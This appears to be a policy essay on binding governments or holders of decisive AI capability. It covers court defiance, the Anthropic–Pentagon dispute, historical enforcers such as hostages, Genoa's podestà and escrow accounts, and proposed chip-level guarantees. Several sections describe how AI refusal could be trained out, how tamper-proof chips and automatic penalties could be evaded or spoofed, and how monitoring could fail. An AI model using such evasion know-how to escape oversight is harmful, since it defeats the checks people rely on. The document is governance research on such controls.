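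A government can also get its way without openly disobeying the courts. *Trump keeps losing in court* (Jouvenal, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has exploited the courts' slow pace and preference for narrow rulings. After the Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs, he used other laws to reimpose tariffs on about 60 countries. Government lawyers promised to warn a judge before work began on a Washington golf course, then gave notice abruptly and cleared 400 trees over a holiday weekend. A court can't undo that, and it would have the same difficulty if a government had already used an AI system to disable a rival.

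### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can promise self-restraint in a purchase contract and leave the supplier to enforce it. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal weapons reliably on its own, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

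Anthropic was a weak enforcer from the start. It could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. Its power came mainly from the Pentagon's desire for the product.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who would never claim "veto power" over it. He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

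Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon made a formal designation on March 3. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had violated the first procurement law. The government justified its three actions only with a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of them. Officials had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

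Anthropic has done worse in Washington, where the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, a 2018 act on supply chain security. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that having Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

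On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would not restore the promise. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so it can buy from companies that don't ask for these restrictions. Courts can protect Anthropic from retaliation for insisting on limits, but they can't make the government accept those limits.

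### The export-control order

The government acted even faster on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models were available again on July 1. A presidential order in June had set up a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to leading models, with an explicit statement that it did not require licenses. OpenAI also limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

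The withdrawal lasted 19 days. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic waited 28 days for a ruling on its emergency motion. At that speed, a court would have ruled after the models were back. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual process for challenging an agency in court, which leaves a company with few legal arguments besides constitutional ones.

For now, the US government is much stronger than a leading AI company, which makes it better able to enforce a company's promises but makes a company less able to restrain it. The government does depend on these companies to some extent. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it, and by August officials were discussing work with its new model, Mythos. If AI companies had all insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had a harder choice.

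Neither episode shows whether the government would obey a ruling that deprived it of something vital. It could comply with Lin's order and still get its AI elsewhere.

### Courts between states

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, has no officers to enforce its judgments. A state that wins can ask the Security Council to act, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto enforcement, including against itself. Alter writes in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?* that scholars know surprisingly little about how international courts affect compliance.

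The limited evidence suggests that governments comply more than one might expect. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, found that states had complied substantially, though imperfectly, with almost all of the recent judgments he examined. For example, Nigeria at first rejected a 2002 judgment that gave the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, a much weaker country. But it withdrew its troops in 2006, under an agreement that the UN and several Western governments witnessed, and completed the handover in 2008.

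However, a high compliance rate partly reflects which disputes reach the court. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form, and states are more likely to consent when they could accept losing. Nigeria also needed good relations with the governments that wanted it to comply.

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 for arming the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument, and stopped taking part. In October 1985 it announced that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. On June 25, 1986, the House of Representatives voted to give the Contras $100 million. Two days later, the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and must stop and pay compensation.

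The United States rejected the ruling. In October 1986 Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for full compliance. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution. Nicaragua never collected compensation. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid and better relations with the United States, dropped the case.

The judgment did some damage to America's reputation, and the General Assembly voted by a large majority for compliance. But it was Congress that ended military aid to the Contras, in 1988, after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. So the effective restraint came from domestic legislators, who controlled money the president needed.

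### When AI does the government's work

If a government could police, fight and run its offices with AI systems it controlled, the threat of losing political support would restrain it less, because in Weingast's and Myerson's models support restrains a ruler only if he needs it. AI could still make defiance of court orders easier to detect, although detection is only useful if somebody can penalise the breach. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* explains that the team that produced the 300-case count used Claude to write programs that searched a public database of court records, then had people check each case.

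Officials' legal duties would also restrain a government less if AI agents replaced most officials. Threats of contempt work because a government's orders pass through many people who don't want to be fined or jailed. Without most of those people, a judge could threaten only the few at the top, who have the most to gain from a breach and control the officers who would have to arrest them.

AI might still improve routine compliance with court orders. Pompilio and Wittes attribute many of the errors in Minnesota and New Jersey partly to understaffed government law offices, and AI could file the missing papers on time. A government could therefore obey a larger share of orders than it does today while becoming better able to refuse the few that matter most to it.

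The wish to restrain future opponents might disappear fastest. If AI let the government in the earlier example reduce its chance of losing an election from 50% to 2%, its expected loss from freeing its opponents from the courts would fall from 20 to 0.8. Believing that it would stay in office would be enough to have this effect, even if the government lacked decisive AI capability.

The habit of obeying courts might last longer, since officials who have always obeyed them may instruct their AI systems to do the same. But that would depend on who gave the instructions, and a new leader could change them much faster than they could replace a civil service.

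### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One response is to build the duty to obey the law into AI systems themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in an article that *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises, propose that advanced AI agents refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their employers want. Under this proposal, a government's AI agents would refuse an illegal order, as a conscientious official should.

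The market may not supply such systems on its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone could make them credibly safe, and notes that it has not come true. Governments are already buying agents, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule allows the Pentagon to use them for any lawful purpose but doesn't require them to refuse unlawful uses.

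*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. Anthropic raised the same problem about surveillance. An officer who reads one person's public posts does little harm, but a system that compiles a file on every citizen from public data could be dangerous even if every step were lawful. The paper adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine.

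An AI system would also need to know whose view of the law to accept. When a federal judge in California struck down a policy of holding immigrants without bond, a senior Justice Department official insisted that the ruling wasn't binding, and officials kept denying detainees a chance of release. An AI system that deferred to the department's lawyers would have denied it too. A better rule would be to follow a court order until a higher court suspends it. This would sometimes block policies that the government is later allowed to pursue, as an appeals court's later decision against that judge shows, but human officials are already supposed to accept such delays.

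The rule would still fail if the government lied to the AI system about the facts. Courts accused the government of misrepresenting facts in five of the 300 habeas cases. An AI agent usually has fewer ways than a judge to check what its operator tells it.

The Pentagon objects that a military system that may refuse orders is unreliable. The judges who ruled against Anthropic took this concern seriously. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government. By that reasoning, a refusal that protects the public could count as a supply chain risk. The objection is strongest when a private company decides what its model will refuse. It would be weaker if Congress wrote the rule and required every supplier to follow it, because the Pentagon could no longer avoid the rule by changing suppliers.

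Since the government could still train the refusal out of its AI systems, Congress would also need inspectors who don't answer to the president and who have the right to test the systems the government actually uses. The inspectors would have to repeat their tests, because the government could alter a system's weights within hours of it passing.

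## Historical cases of rulers and states bound by outsiders

Rulers and states have sometimes given outsiders real power over themselves, usually to get something they couldn't get otherwise, such as a truce, a loan or the return of frozen money. These six cases include successes and failures. In several of them the promisor's position later improved, which is when the theory of shifting power predicts a promise is most likely to be broken.

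### Medieval hostages

Medieval rulers handed over relatives and followers as hostages to guarantee treaties, surrenders and debts. In principle, the holder could kill the hostages if the ruler broke the agreement. In *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012), the historian Adam Kosto shows that rulers often broke these agreements but holders rarely executed hostages. A Strange History blog post, *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (2012), cites his count of about 30 killings, apparently out of 1,500 cases.

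That is 2%, but the risk to a hostage after a breach was higher, because many of those who gave hostages kept their word. If they broke one agreement in five, for example, holders would have killed hostages after about 10% of breaches. Some holders also starved or mutilated hostages, and chroniclers surely missed some deaths. Even so, a ruler who broke his word had a good chance of getting his son back alive.

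A foreign prince held hostage in Rome might also grow up among senators' sons and go home as, in Strange History's description, a bridge between two peoples. This could help with the type shift problem, since the holder might have helped to bring up the promisor's successor.

An enforcer who killed hostages didn't necessarily restore obedience. Welsh leaders gave hostages to King John of England after he invaded in 1211. When they rebelled the next year, he hanged 28 of the hostages, but the Welsh kept fighting. By 1215 a revolt by his own barons had weakened John, and in Magna Carta he had to promise to return the Welsh hostages he still held as security, including a son of Llywelyn, the leading Welsh prince.

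Whether a promise was kept could depend heavily on the ruler who made it, as a French case shows. The English captured King John II of France in battle and let him go home in 1360 after he promised a ransom of three million gold crowns. He left dozens of hostages, including two of his sons. When one son escaped in 1363, John went back to captivity in London, where he died. His successor, Charles V, rebuilt the French army and was at war with England again by 1369, with much of the ransom still unpaid.

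### Genoa's hired governor

In twelfth-century Genoa, two powerful clans, the Carmadinos and the Manecianos, agreed to govern the city together, but they had no ruler above them to enforce the agreement. In *Building a State*, the economic historian Avner Greif argues that each clan kept the peace mainly because it feared the other's soldiers. As overseas trade made Genoa richer, control of the city became more valuable. The clans fought civil wars in 1164–69 and 1189–94.

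In 1194 the German emperor wanted Genoa's fleet for an attack on Sicily, and his agent proposed that an outsider, called a podestà, govern the city as its military leader, judge and administrator. When the first podestà died, the Genoese chose another without consulting the emperor. They went on hiring outsiders, usually for a year at a time.

Suppose each clan has 500 men and the podestà brings 200. He would lose a fight against either clan, so he can't make himself dictator. But if one clan attacks the other, he joins the defenders and together they have 700 men against 500, so neither clan has a reason to attack. He fights only if the defenders do, which stops them from leaving the fighting to him.

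His weakness also made him harder to bribe. A clan might offer him a fortune to help it seize the city, but once in power it would have 500 men to his 200 and little reason to pay him, so a generous salary was worth more to him than the clan's promise.

Genoa's rules kept him independent:

- A council with members from different parts of the city chose him, so that no clan could control the choice.
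- He and his close relatives could not marry, trade, buy property or even socialise with the Genoese.
- He moved between districts, each of which had a dominant clan, until the city built a special residence.
- At the end of his term he had to stay for 15 days while auditors examined his conduct, and pay a fine for any violations. He and his soldiers then had to leave and stay away for several years.

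Other Italian cities hired podestàs too, so a man who served Genoa well could expect another job. Genoa had to treat him fairly if it wanted good candidates in future.

No podestà ever tried to seize Genoa. The city's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year in the first two decades under the podestà, about twice as fast as before, although peace was probably not the only reason.

The system lasted until 1339, about 145 years. The podestà discouraged the clans from fighting but never disarmed them. They kept fortifying their houses and recruiting followers, and newly rich families formed armed factions of their own. Genoa's growing wealth made a successful revolt more profitable, but the punishment for a failed one did not increase as much. In the example, once one clan has 800 men, the podestà and the other clan can no longer stop it. Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the two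 centuries after 1339.

Historians disagree about why the system worked. Some see the podestà as a professional administrator, and others think he imposed peace by force. Greif replies that an administrator couldn't have ended the civil wars, and that a man strong enough to impose peace on his own would have made himself ruler. His account is persuasive for Genoa, but in Pisa one clan soon controlled the office.

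Genoa's creditors later didn't need an outside enforcer, because they controlled the taxes that repaid them and could defend that control. After Venice defeated Genoa in 1381, the city couldn't repay its debts, so it handed over some of its taxes to its creditors. They organised themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio, which came to administer most of the towns in Genoa's territory. Machiavelli observed that anyone who took power in Genoa had to respect the bank's rights, because it had money, influence and its own arms.

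### The Algiers Accords

In January 1981 Iran released 52 Americans it had held since November 1979, under accords that Algeria had brokered. The United States agreed to return frozen Iranian assets and to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts. Iran promised to pay whatever a new tribunal in The Hague awarded to American claimants. The claimants were giving up their hold on Iranian property in the United States, so they needed another guarantee that Iran would pay.

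The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes how the guarantee worked. As American banks released Iran's money, half went to Iran and half into a security account, until the account held $1 billion. A Dutch bank kept the account, and Algeria's central bank served as escrow agent. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to restore it to that level promptly, and could use the account's interest to do so. This duty would last until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award.

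The first $1 billion came from Iranian money that American banks already held. The United States secured this deposit in 1981, while holding that money still gave it leverage. Iran would have to fund any later top-ups.

Iran topped up the account for years. In November 1992 several large awards reduced the balance to $254 million, and Iran stopped restoring it to the minimum. It argued that the private claims still open came to no more than $62 million before interest, so the account already held enough. In 2000 the tribunal rejected this argument, because the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank over time but had not done so. But it declined to order payment, and wrote that it expected Iran to comply.

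Iran didn't comply. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the tribunal admitted that its expectation had been wrong and formally requested payment, noting that it had no power to enforce its decisions. The United States had also asked it to suspend Iran's claims until Iran topped up the account, but the tribunal ruled that it had no power to do this either.

The American claimants still largely succeeded. In 2016 John Kerry, then secretary of state, said that the tribunal had resolved about 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years and that the awards had led to payments of more than $2.5 billion, according to Daily Sabah (2016). The original $1 billion could not have covered that, so the top-ups mattered while many claims were open. Iran could refuse to add money, but it couldn't stop the Dutch bank from paying awards from the money already there.

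### Chad's oil revenue

In 2000 the World Bank agreed to help finance a pipeline that would carry Chad's oil through Cameroon to the coast. Many people, including some at the Bank, feared that Chad's government would misuse the income. In a 1999 law, Chad had promised to save 10% of its royalties and dividends for future generations and to spend most of the rest on priorities such as health, education and transport. The oil companies would pay Chad's revenue into an escrow account in London.

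*The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes how this arrangement broke down. The oil flowed earlier than planned and sold for much more. The government's annual revenue rose from about $112 million in 2000 to over $2 billion in 2008, almost 90% of it from oil. Chad also faced a rebellion, and its government wanted to spend more on security.

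Chad amended the law on December 29, 2005. President Idriss Déby ratified the change in January 2006, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*. The amendment abolished the fund for future generations, let the government take the $36 million in it, and made security a priority. The Bank suspended $124 million in loans and froze $125 million in the London account, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles* reports.

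Chad couldn't reach the frozen money, but it could pressure the oil companies that paid into the account, because their oil fields were in Chad. According to the International Crisis Group, the government threatened the oil consortium. The companies then temporarily stopped paying into the account at the government's request, with a waiver from the lenders. One person who spoke to the Bank's evaluators said the account had turned out to be a flimsy safeguard.

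In a new agreement with the Bank in July 2006, Chad promised to devote 70% of its whole budget to priority sectors, but in 2007 it managed about 58%. The Bank now wanted to end its involvement, and in 2008 it persuaded Chad to repay the $65.7 million outstanding on its loans for the programme early. That equalled about seven months of government revenue in 2000 but only 12 days' worth in 2008.

The evaluators blame the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment, which they think no better design could have made up for. This puts a little too much weight on the government's sincerity. The same government accepted the Bank's conditions when it needed the Bank to get the pipeline built, and abandoned them once the pipeline was earning money. A more sincere government might also have broken the agreement while rebels were attacking the capital. The evaluators do credit the Bank with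 securing better environmental protection and more spending on priority sectors than Chad would otherwise have had.

### Hong Kong

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to hand Hong Kong to China in 1997. China promised that Hong Kong would keep its capitalist system, independent courts, freedoms and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years. The two governments registered the declaration at the United Nations as a treaty, but it gave no court or arbitrator the power to settle disputes. Britain also held nothing that China would forfeit if it broke its promise.

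China had its own reasons to keep the promise at first. In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was almost a fifth the size of mainland China's, and foreign investors used the city as their way into the country. By 2020 Hong Kong's economy was less than 3% the size of the mainland's. China's economy was smaller than Britain's in 1997 but more than five times as large in 2020. China therefore had relatively less to lose by damaging Hong Kong and less reason to fear Britain.

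In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the Sino-British Joint Declaration a historical document with no practical significance. After mass protests in 2019, China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, bypassing the city's legislature. In 2021 it reduced the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. Britain said China was in continuing breach of the declaration. China denied this and said Hong Kong was an internal matter.

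Britain suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and offered many residents a route to British citizenship. The United States imposed sanctions on officials and ended Hong Kong's special trade treatment. China did not reverse its policy. The offer of citizenship has probably been the most useful response, because it helped some of the people the promise was meant to protect, whether or not China suffered any consequences.

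China's growth is only part of the explanation. Britain couldn't have defended Hong Kong in 1984 either, and its lease on most of the territory was about to run out, so it had little bargaining power from the start. China also had a new leader by 2020, and the protests may have convinced him that he had more to gain from tighter control. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs rules and low taxes, which are the parts of the promise that China has most reason to keep because they make the city useful as a financial centre.

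### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN's sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could veto a Security Council resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a party to the deal reported that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Russia and China could not prevent this with a veto, because vetoing the resolution to continue the relief would let the sanctions return.

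France, Germany and Britain began this process, known as snapback, in late August 2025. They had to act before October, when the mechanism was due to expire. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% purity, above the deal's limit of 3.67%, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. On September 19 a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, as Mishra (2025) reported for UN News. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay also received only four, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned the next day.

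Iran responded to the return of UN sanctions by moving to suspend an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions therefore made further breaches harder to detect, and their economic effect was probably small. The analyst Darya Dolzikova, quoted in The Common Sense's *UN Sanctions Return on Iran as Legitimacy of Global Order Questioned*, expected them to have "limited material impact" because most of the pressure on Iran comes from America's own sanctions.

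Russia and China say the sanctions never legally returned. They couldn't block the snapback, but they could obstruct the work that followed, because running a sanctions regime requires ordinary decisions by the Council. By August 2026, the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees because of the dispute, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. About a week later, Russia and China vetoed a proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

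Snapback also penalised only one side. The United States, the deal's strongest party, had promised sanctions relief, but it faced no automatic penalty when it withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran could respond only by reducing its own compliance. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, the attempt failed because most Council members said it had given up that right by leaving.

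### Whether distance or balance kept enforcement alive

Enforcers were most successful when they already held the asset and could use it without a difficult decision. The cases differ on both points.

| Case | What the enforcer held | What the promisor could still do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval hostages | People | Break its word and hope for mercy | Frequent breaches, few executions |
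| Genoa | A small army | Build up its own forces | About 145 years of relative order, then civil wars |
| Algiers Accords | Cash in a Dutch bank | Refuse to add more | The bank paid awards, but Iran let the balance fall |
| Chad | Cash in London | Threaten the companies that supplied it | A brief freeze, then a weaker deal and repayment |
| Hong Kong | Nothing | Change the territory's laws | Much of the promised autonomy lost after 23 years |
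| Iran snapback | A legal trigger | Restrict inspections and rely on allies | Sanctions returned, but two major powers reject them |

The Dutch bank had a much easier task than the holder of a medieval hostage. It only had to transfer money when the tribunal made an award, while the holder had to kill someone, perhaps a child he knew, and risk a feud. Chad's account was also out of the government's reach, but most of the money meant to secure its promise was to come from oil still underground in Chad. A promisor that pledges future income can often interfere with its source.

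Genoa is the best evidence that a balance of power can sustain a promise, though the podestà's 200 men in the example were useful only because two larger forces were evenly matched. The division of power had mixed results in the Security Council, where Russia and China lacked the votes to continue Iran's sanctions relief, but each had enough power to obstruct the sanctions afterwards.

Chad broke its promise after it stopped needing the World Bank's money, though it never became strong enough to overpower the Bank's member governments. China also broke its promise without having to defeat Britain.

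These cases can't show how often any of the designs works. They are well known partly because they were unusual or ended dramatically, and historians know less about arrangements that were never tested. Governments that expected an enforcer to fail may never have signed an agreement. Even six successes drawn at random would not be strong evidence of reliability, since a design that works only 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

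The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. Iran's security account had a neutral holder, a fixed purpose, a court that both sides had accepted and money that was already abroad. Chad had a similar account, but it also faced a rebellion and its income rose twentyfold. Nobody can tell from these two cases whether Chad would have kept its promise if the oil price had stayed low.

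The most encouraging case, the Algiers Accords, is a poor test of the power shift problem, because Iran remained far weaker than the United States throughout. The case shows that an escrow account can pay claims against an unwilling state, but not that an account in the Netherlands would be safe from a state strong enough to force the Dutch to hand it over.

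## Proposed designs for binding a holder of decisive AI capability

None of these historical promisors had anything like decisive AI capability. Researchers have begun to design arrangements for binding a promisor that might have it. Nobody has yet used these designs for this purpose, so the studies show what might work but not how often it would. Several of the designs also need technology that doesn't exist yet.

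### Chips held abroad

The most practical version of Patell and Guest's proposed national deposit uses AI chips. The United States would house many of its chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely to train and run AI. If the United States broke its promise of restraint, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Using chips abroad as the deposit makes it easier to decide when to return it, because the United States could still use the chips and so could leave them there indefinitely. If the deposit were money that had to be returned on a known date, the United States could wait for the money and then attack. Alternatively, whoever held the deposit could keep it until long after American AI reached an agreed level. Rivals could use the time to catch up or to negotiate a new international order. But if the American lead kept growing, the delay would only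 postpone the danger.

It is also hard to say how large the deposit should be, because an amount that would still deter a much richer country may be politically impossible today. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But an artefact deters only a leader who cares about it. A promise to top up a deposit also needs an enforcer. Iran, for example, stopped refilling its security account in The Hague after about a decade.

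Chips have an advantage as a deposit. If an agreement required the United States to keep 40% of its AI chips abroad, the deposit would grow with its AI industry. But inspectors would have to count the chips inside the United States to check the percentage. The United States might also decide that the other 60% were enough to win with, and that it could replace the chips held abroad within a few years.

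A country that can dominate its rivals may also be able to take back the chips it deposited with a host. Patell and Guest would partly address this by having the host destroy the chips as soon as it notices an attack on anyone. The United States would then have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. The host would still have to be willing to provoke a country that had just shown what it could do, and medieval rulers seldom killed their hostages even when doing so was much less dangerous.

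The host might also be tempted to seize the chips when nobody has broken a promise, since AI chips are valuable to almost everyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) offers one answer, describing chips that would wipe their memory or permanently disable themselves if someone tampered with them. Such chips would be worth a lot to the United States and little to the host, as Friedman recommends for a hostage, but they couldn't compensate the victims of a breach.

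### Weapons that can only defend

A state could instead limit what its weapons can do. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. These are weapons with built-in constraints on offensive use, such as an interceptor that can fire only after someone else has attacked. Its owner couldn't use it for a first strike, meaning a surprise attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The locks that stop officers from launching nuclear weapons without authorisation are a modest precedent. However, they restrain individuals, and the government that installed the locks can open them whenever it likes.

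Rivals would need to confirm that the constraints were real, that nobody could remove them, and that they applied to most of the arsenal, since a state with a few active shields and a large ordinary army could attack with the army.

The weapon itself has to determine correctly whether an attack has happened. Its owner would have a reason to fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy would want to hide a real one to keep it locked. This could also spoil the negotiations, because each side has an incentive to argue for criteria it secretly knows how to exploit.

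A limit based on location is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own position. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. But that missile couldn't retaliate against the rival either, so a state that converted all its missiles would give up its nuclear deterrent. Location limits make more sense for drones and interceptors that a state needs only at home.

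Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine an AI-controlled drone trained to refuse offensive missions, with chips that let rivals verify this. They call it one of their most speculative ideas. It isn't obvious, for example, whether destroying a launcher on enemy territory during a war counts as defence.

### Automatic penalties

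Under a third proposal from Patell and Guest, automatic degradation, a state would automatically lose important assets if it launched a first strike. In their toy example, a switch cuts the power to the state's main military data centres when sensors detect the strike. Nobody would have to decide to impose the penalty, so it wouldn't depend on a host or enforcer who might be too afraid or reluctant to act.

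The UN's snapback sanctions on Iran had a similar structure, except that the Security Council could vote to stop them. Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic penalty should have an override like this. A dominant state might find a way to use the override to escape the penalty after a real breach, but without an override, a false alarm could be disastrous.

False alarms would be a serious problem even if they were rare. If the sensors had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years. An enemy might also fake the evidence of a first strike and then attack while its victim's data centres were down. The harsher the penalty, the more an enemy would gain by doing this. Locking the data centres for a month instead of destroying them would limit the damage from a mistake, but an aggressive government might gladly accept a month without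 them in order to strike first.

A state could also escape both kinds of restriction by building new weapons or AI systems without them. Patell and Guest suggest that discovering such a project could trigger the penalty. This would help only if someone could find the project, and a secret laboratory is much harder to detect than a war.

### Commitments built into chips

AI chips might be able to enforce some promises themselves. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could monitor the data and instructions passing in and out, sign statements about what the chip had done, and block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key, so it could no longer sign statements.

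The owner could then make what the proposal calls a binding commitment by choosing a rule and a fixed term. The chip would apply the rule until the term ended, even if the owner changed its mind. Suppose a country makes a one-year commitment not to train any model above a certain size on its chips, and extends it by six months every six months. Rivals would always have at least six months of protection left, so they would have six months' warning if the country failed to renew. The warning would be valuable because, in Powell's model of war, a sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one.

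Two countries that don't trust each other could take turns committing a few chips at a time, much as Schelling's donors alternate small payments. Binding commitments also help with the type shift problem, because a new leader would inherit chips that still follow the old rule.

Others could verify a lot without learning the owner's secrets. If three chips worked on a training run, each would produce a signed receipt for the computation it contributed. The processors would add up the receipts and issue a single statement that the total was below the agreed limit, without revealing the exact figure. An owner could show that it had not trained a forbidden model by accounting for everything its chips did over a period and proving that this work used their full capacity. The processors could also confirm a chip's approximate location, or report how a model did on a safety test without revealing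 the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

Software alone could in principle prove some of these claims, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says such purely cryptographic methods are still "egregiously expensive" for AI.

A chip can enforce only rules about computation, such as a limit on the size of a training run. It can't detect whether someone searching a computer system for flaws wants to repair them or exploit them, so it couldn't enforce a promise not to dominate other countries. The chip's owner would have to promise something narrower, such as not training models above a certain size, and rivals would have to believe that this was enough to keep them safe.

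The rule also covers only chips that have the extra hardware. A country that makes its own chips could go back to producing unrestricted ones, although Aarne and Petrie expect this to be slow enough for others to react. They propose having international inspectors watch the factories and relying on intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres.

The complete system is still a proposal, though some of its parts exist. Current AI chips can encrypt data and prove certain facts about their own configuration. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers software and firmware changes as well as new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and classes on-chip metering, which counts the computation a chip performs, as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

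Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms had started when the review appeared in April 2026, metering would be widespread enough sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. AI may speed up the engineering, but it may also make the metering necessary sooner. Ansari adds that such rules are feasible now because so few companies can make advanced chips, and that this opportunity is shrinking.

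The review recommends aiming for chips that reveal tampering rather than chips that are impossible to tamper with. This seems the more realistic goal, and nuclear inspectors already work to the same standard. However, it requires someone who can respond when evidence of tampering appears.

Simpler checks could come sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses inspecting chips in person and estimating their location from how quickly they respond to a trusted server. These methods can detect violations but not stop them.

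### The Windfall Clause

Firms could instead promise to donate part of any windfall from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a scale that works like income tax, except that the brackets depend on the firm's profits as a share of world output. In its example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the firm donates | Donation in the example |
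|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 |

The firm owes about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. Because the brackets grow with the world economy, general growth or inflation wouldn't bring an ordinary successful company under the pledge.

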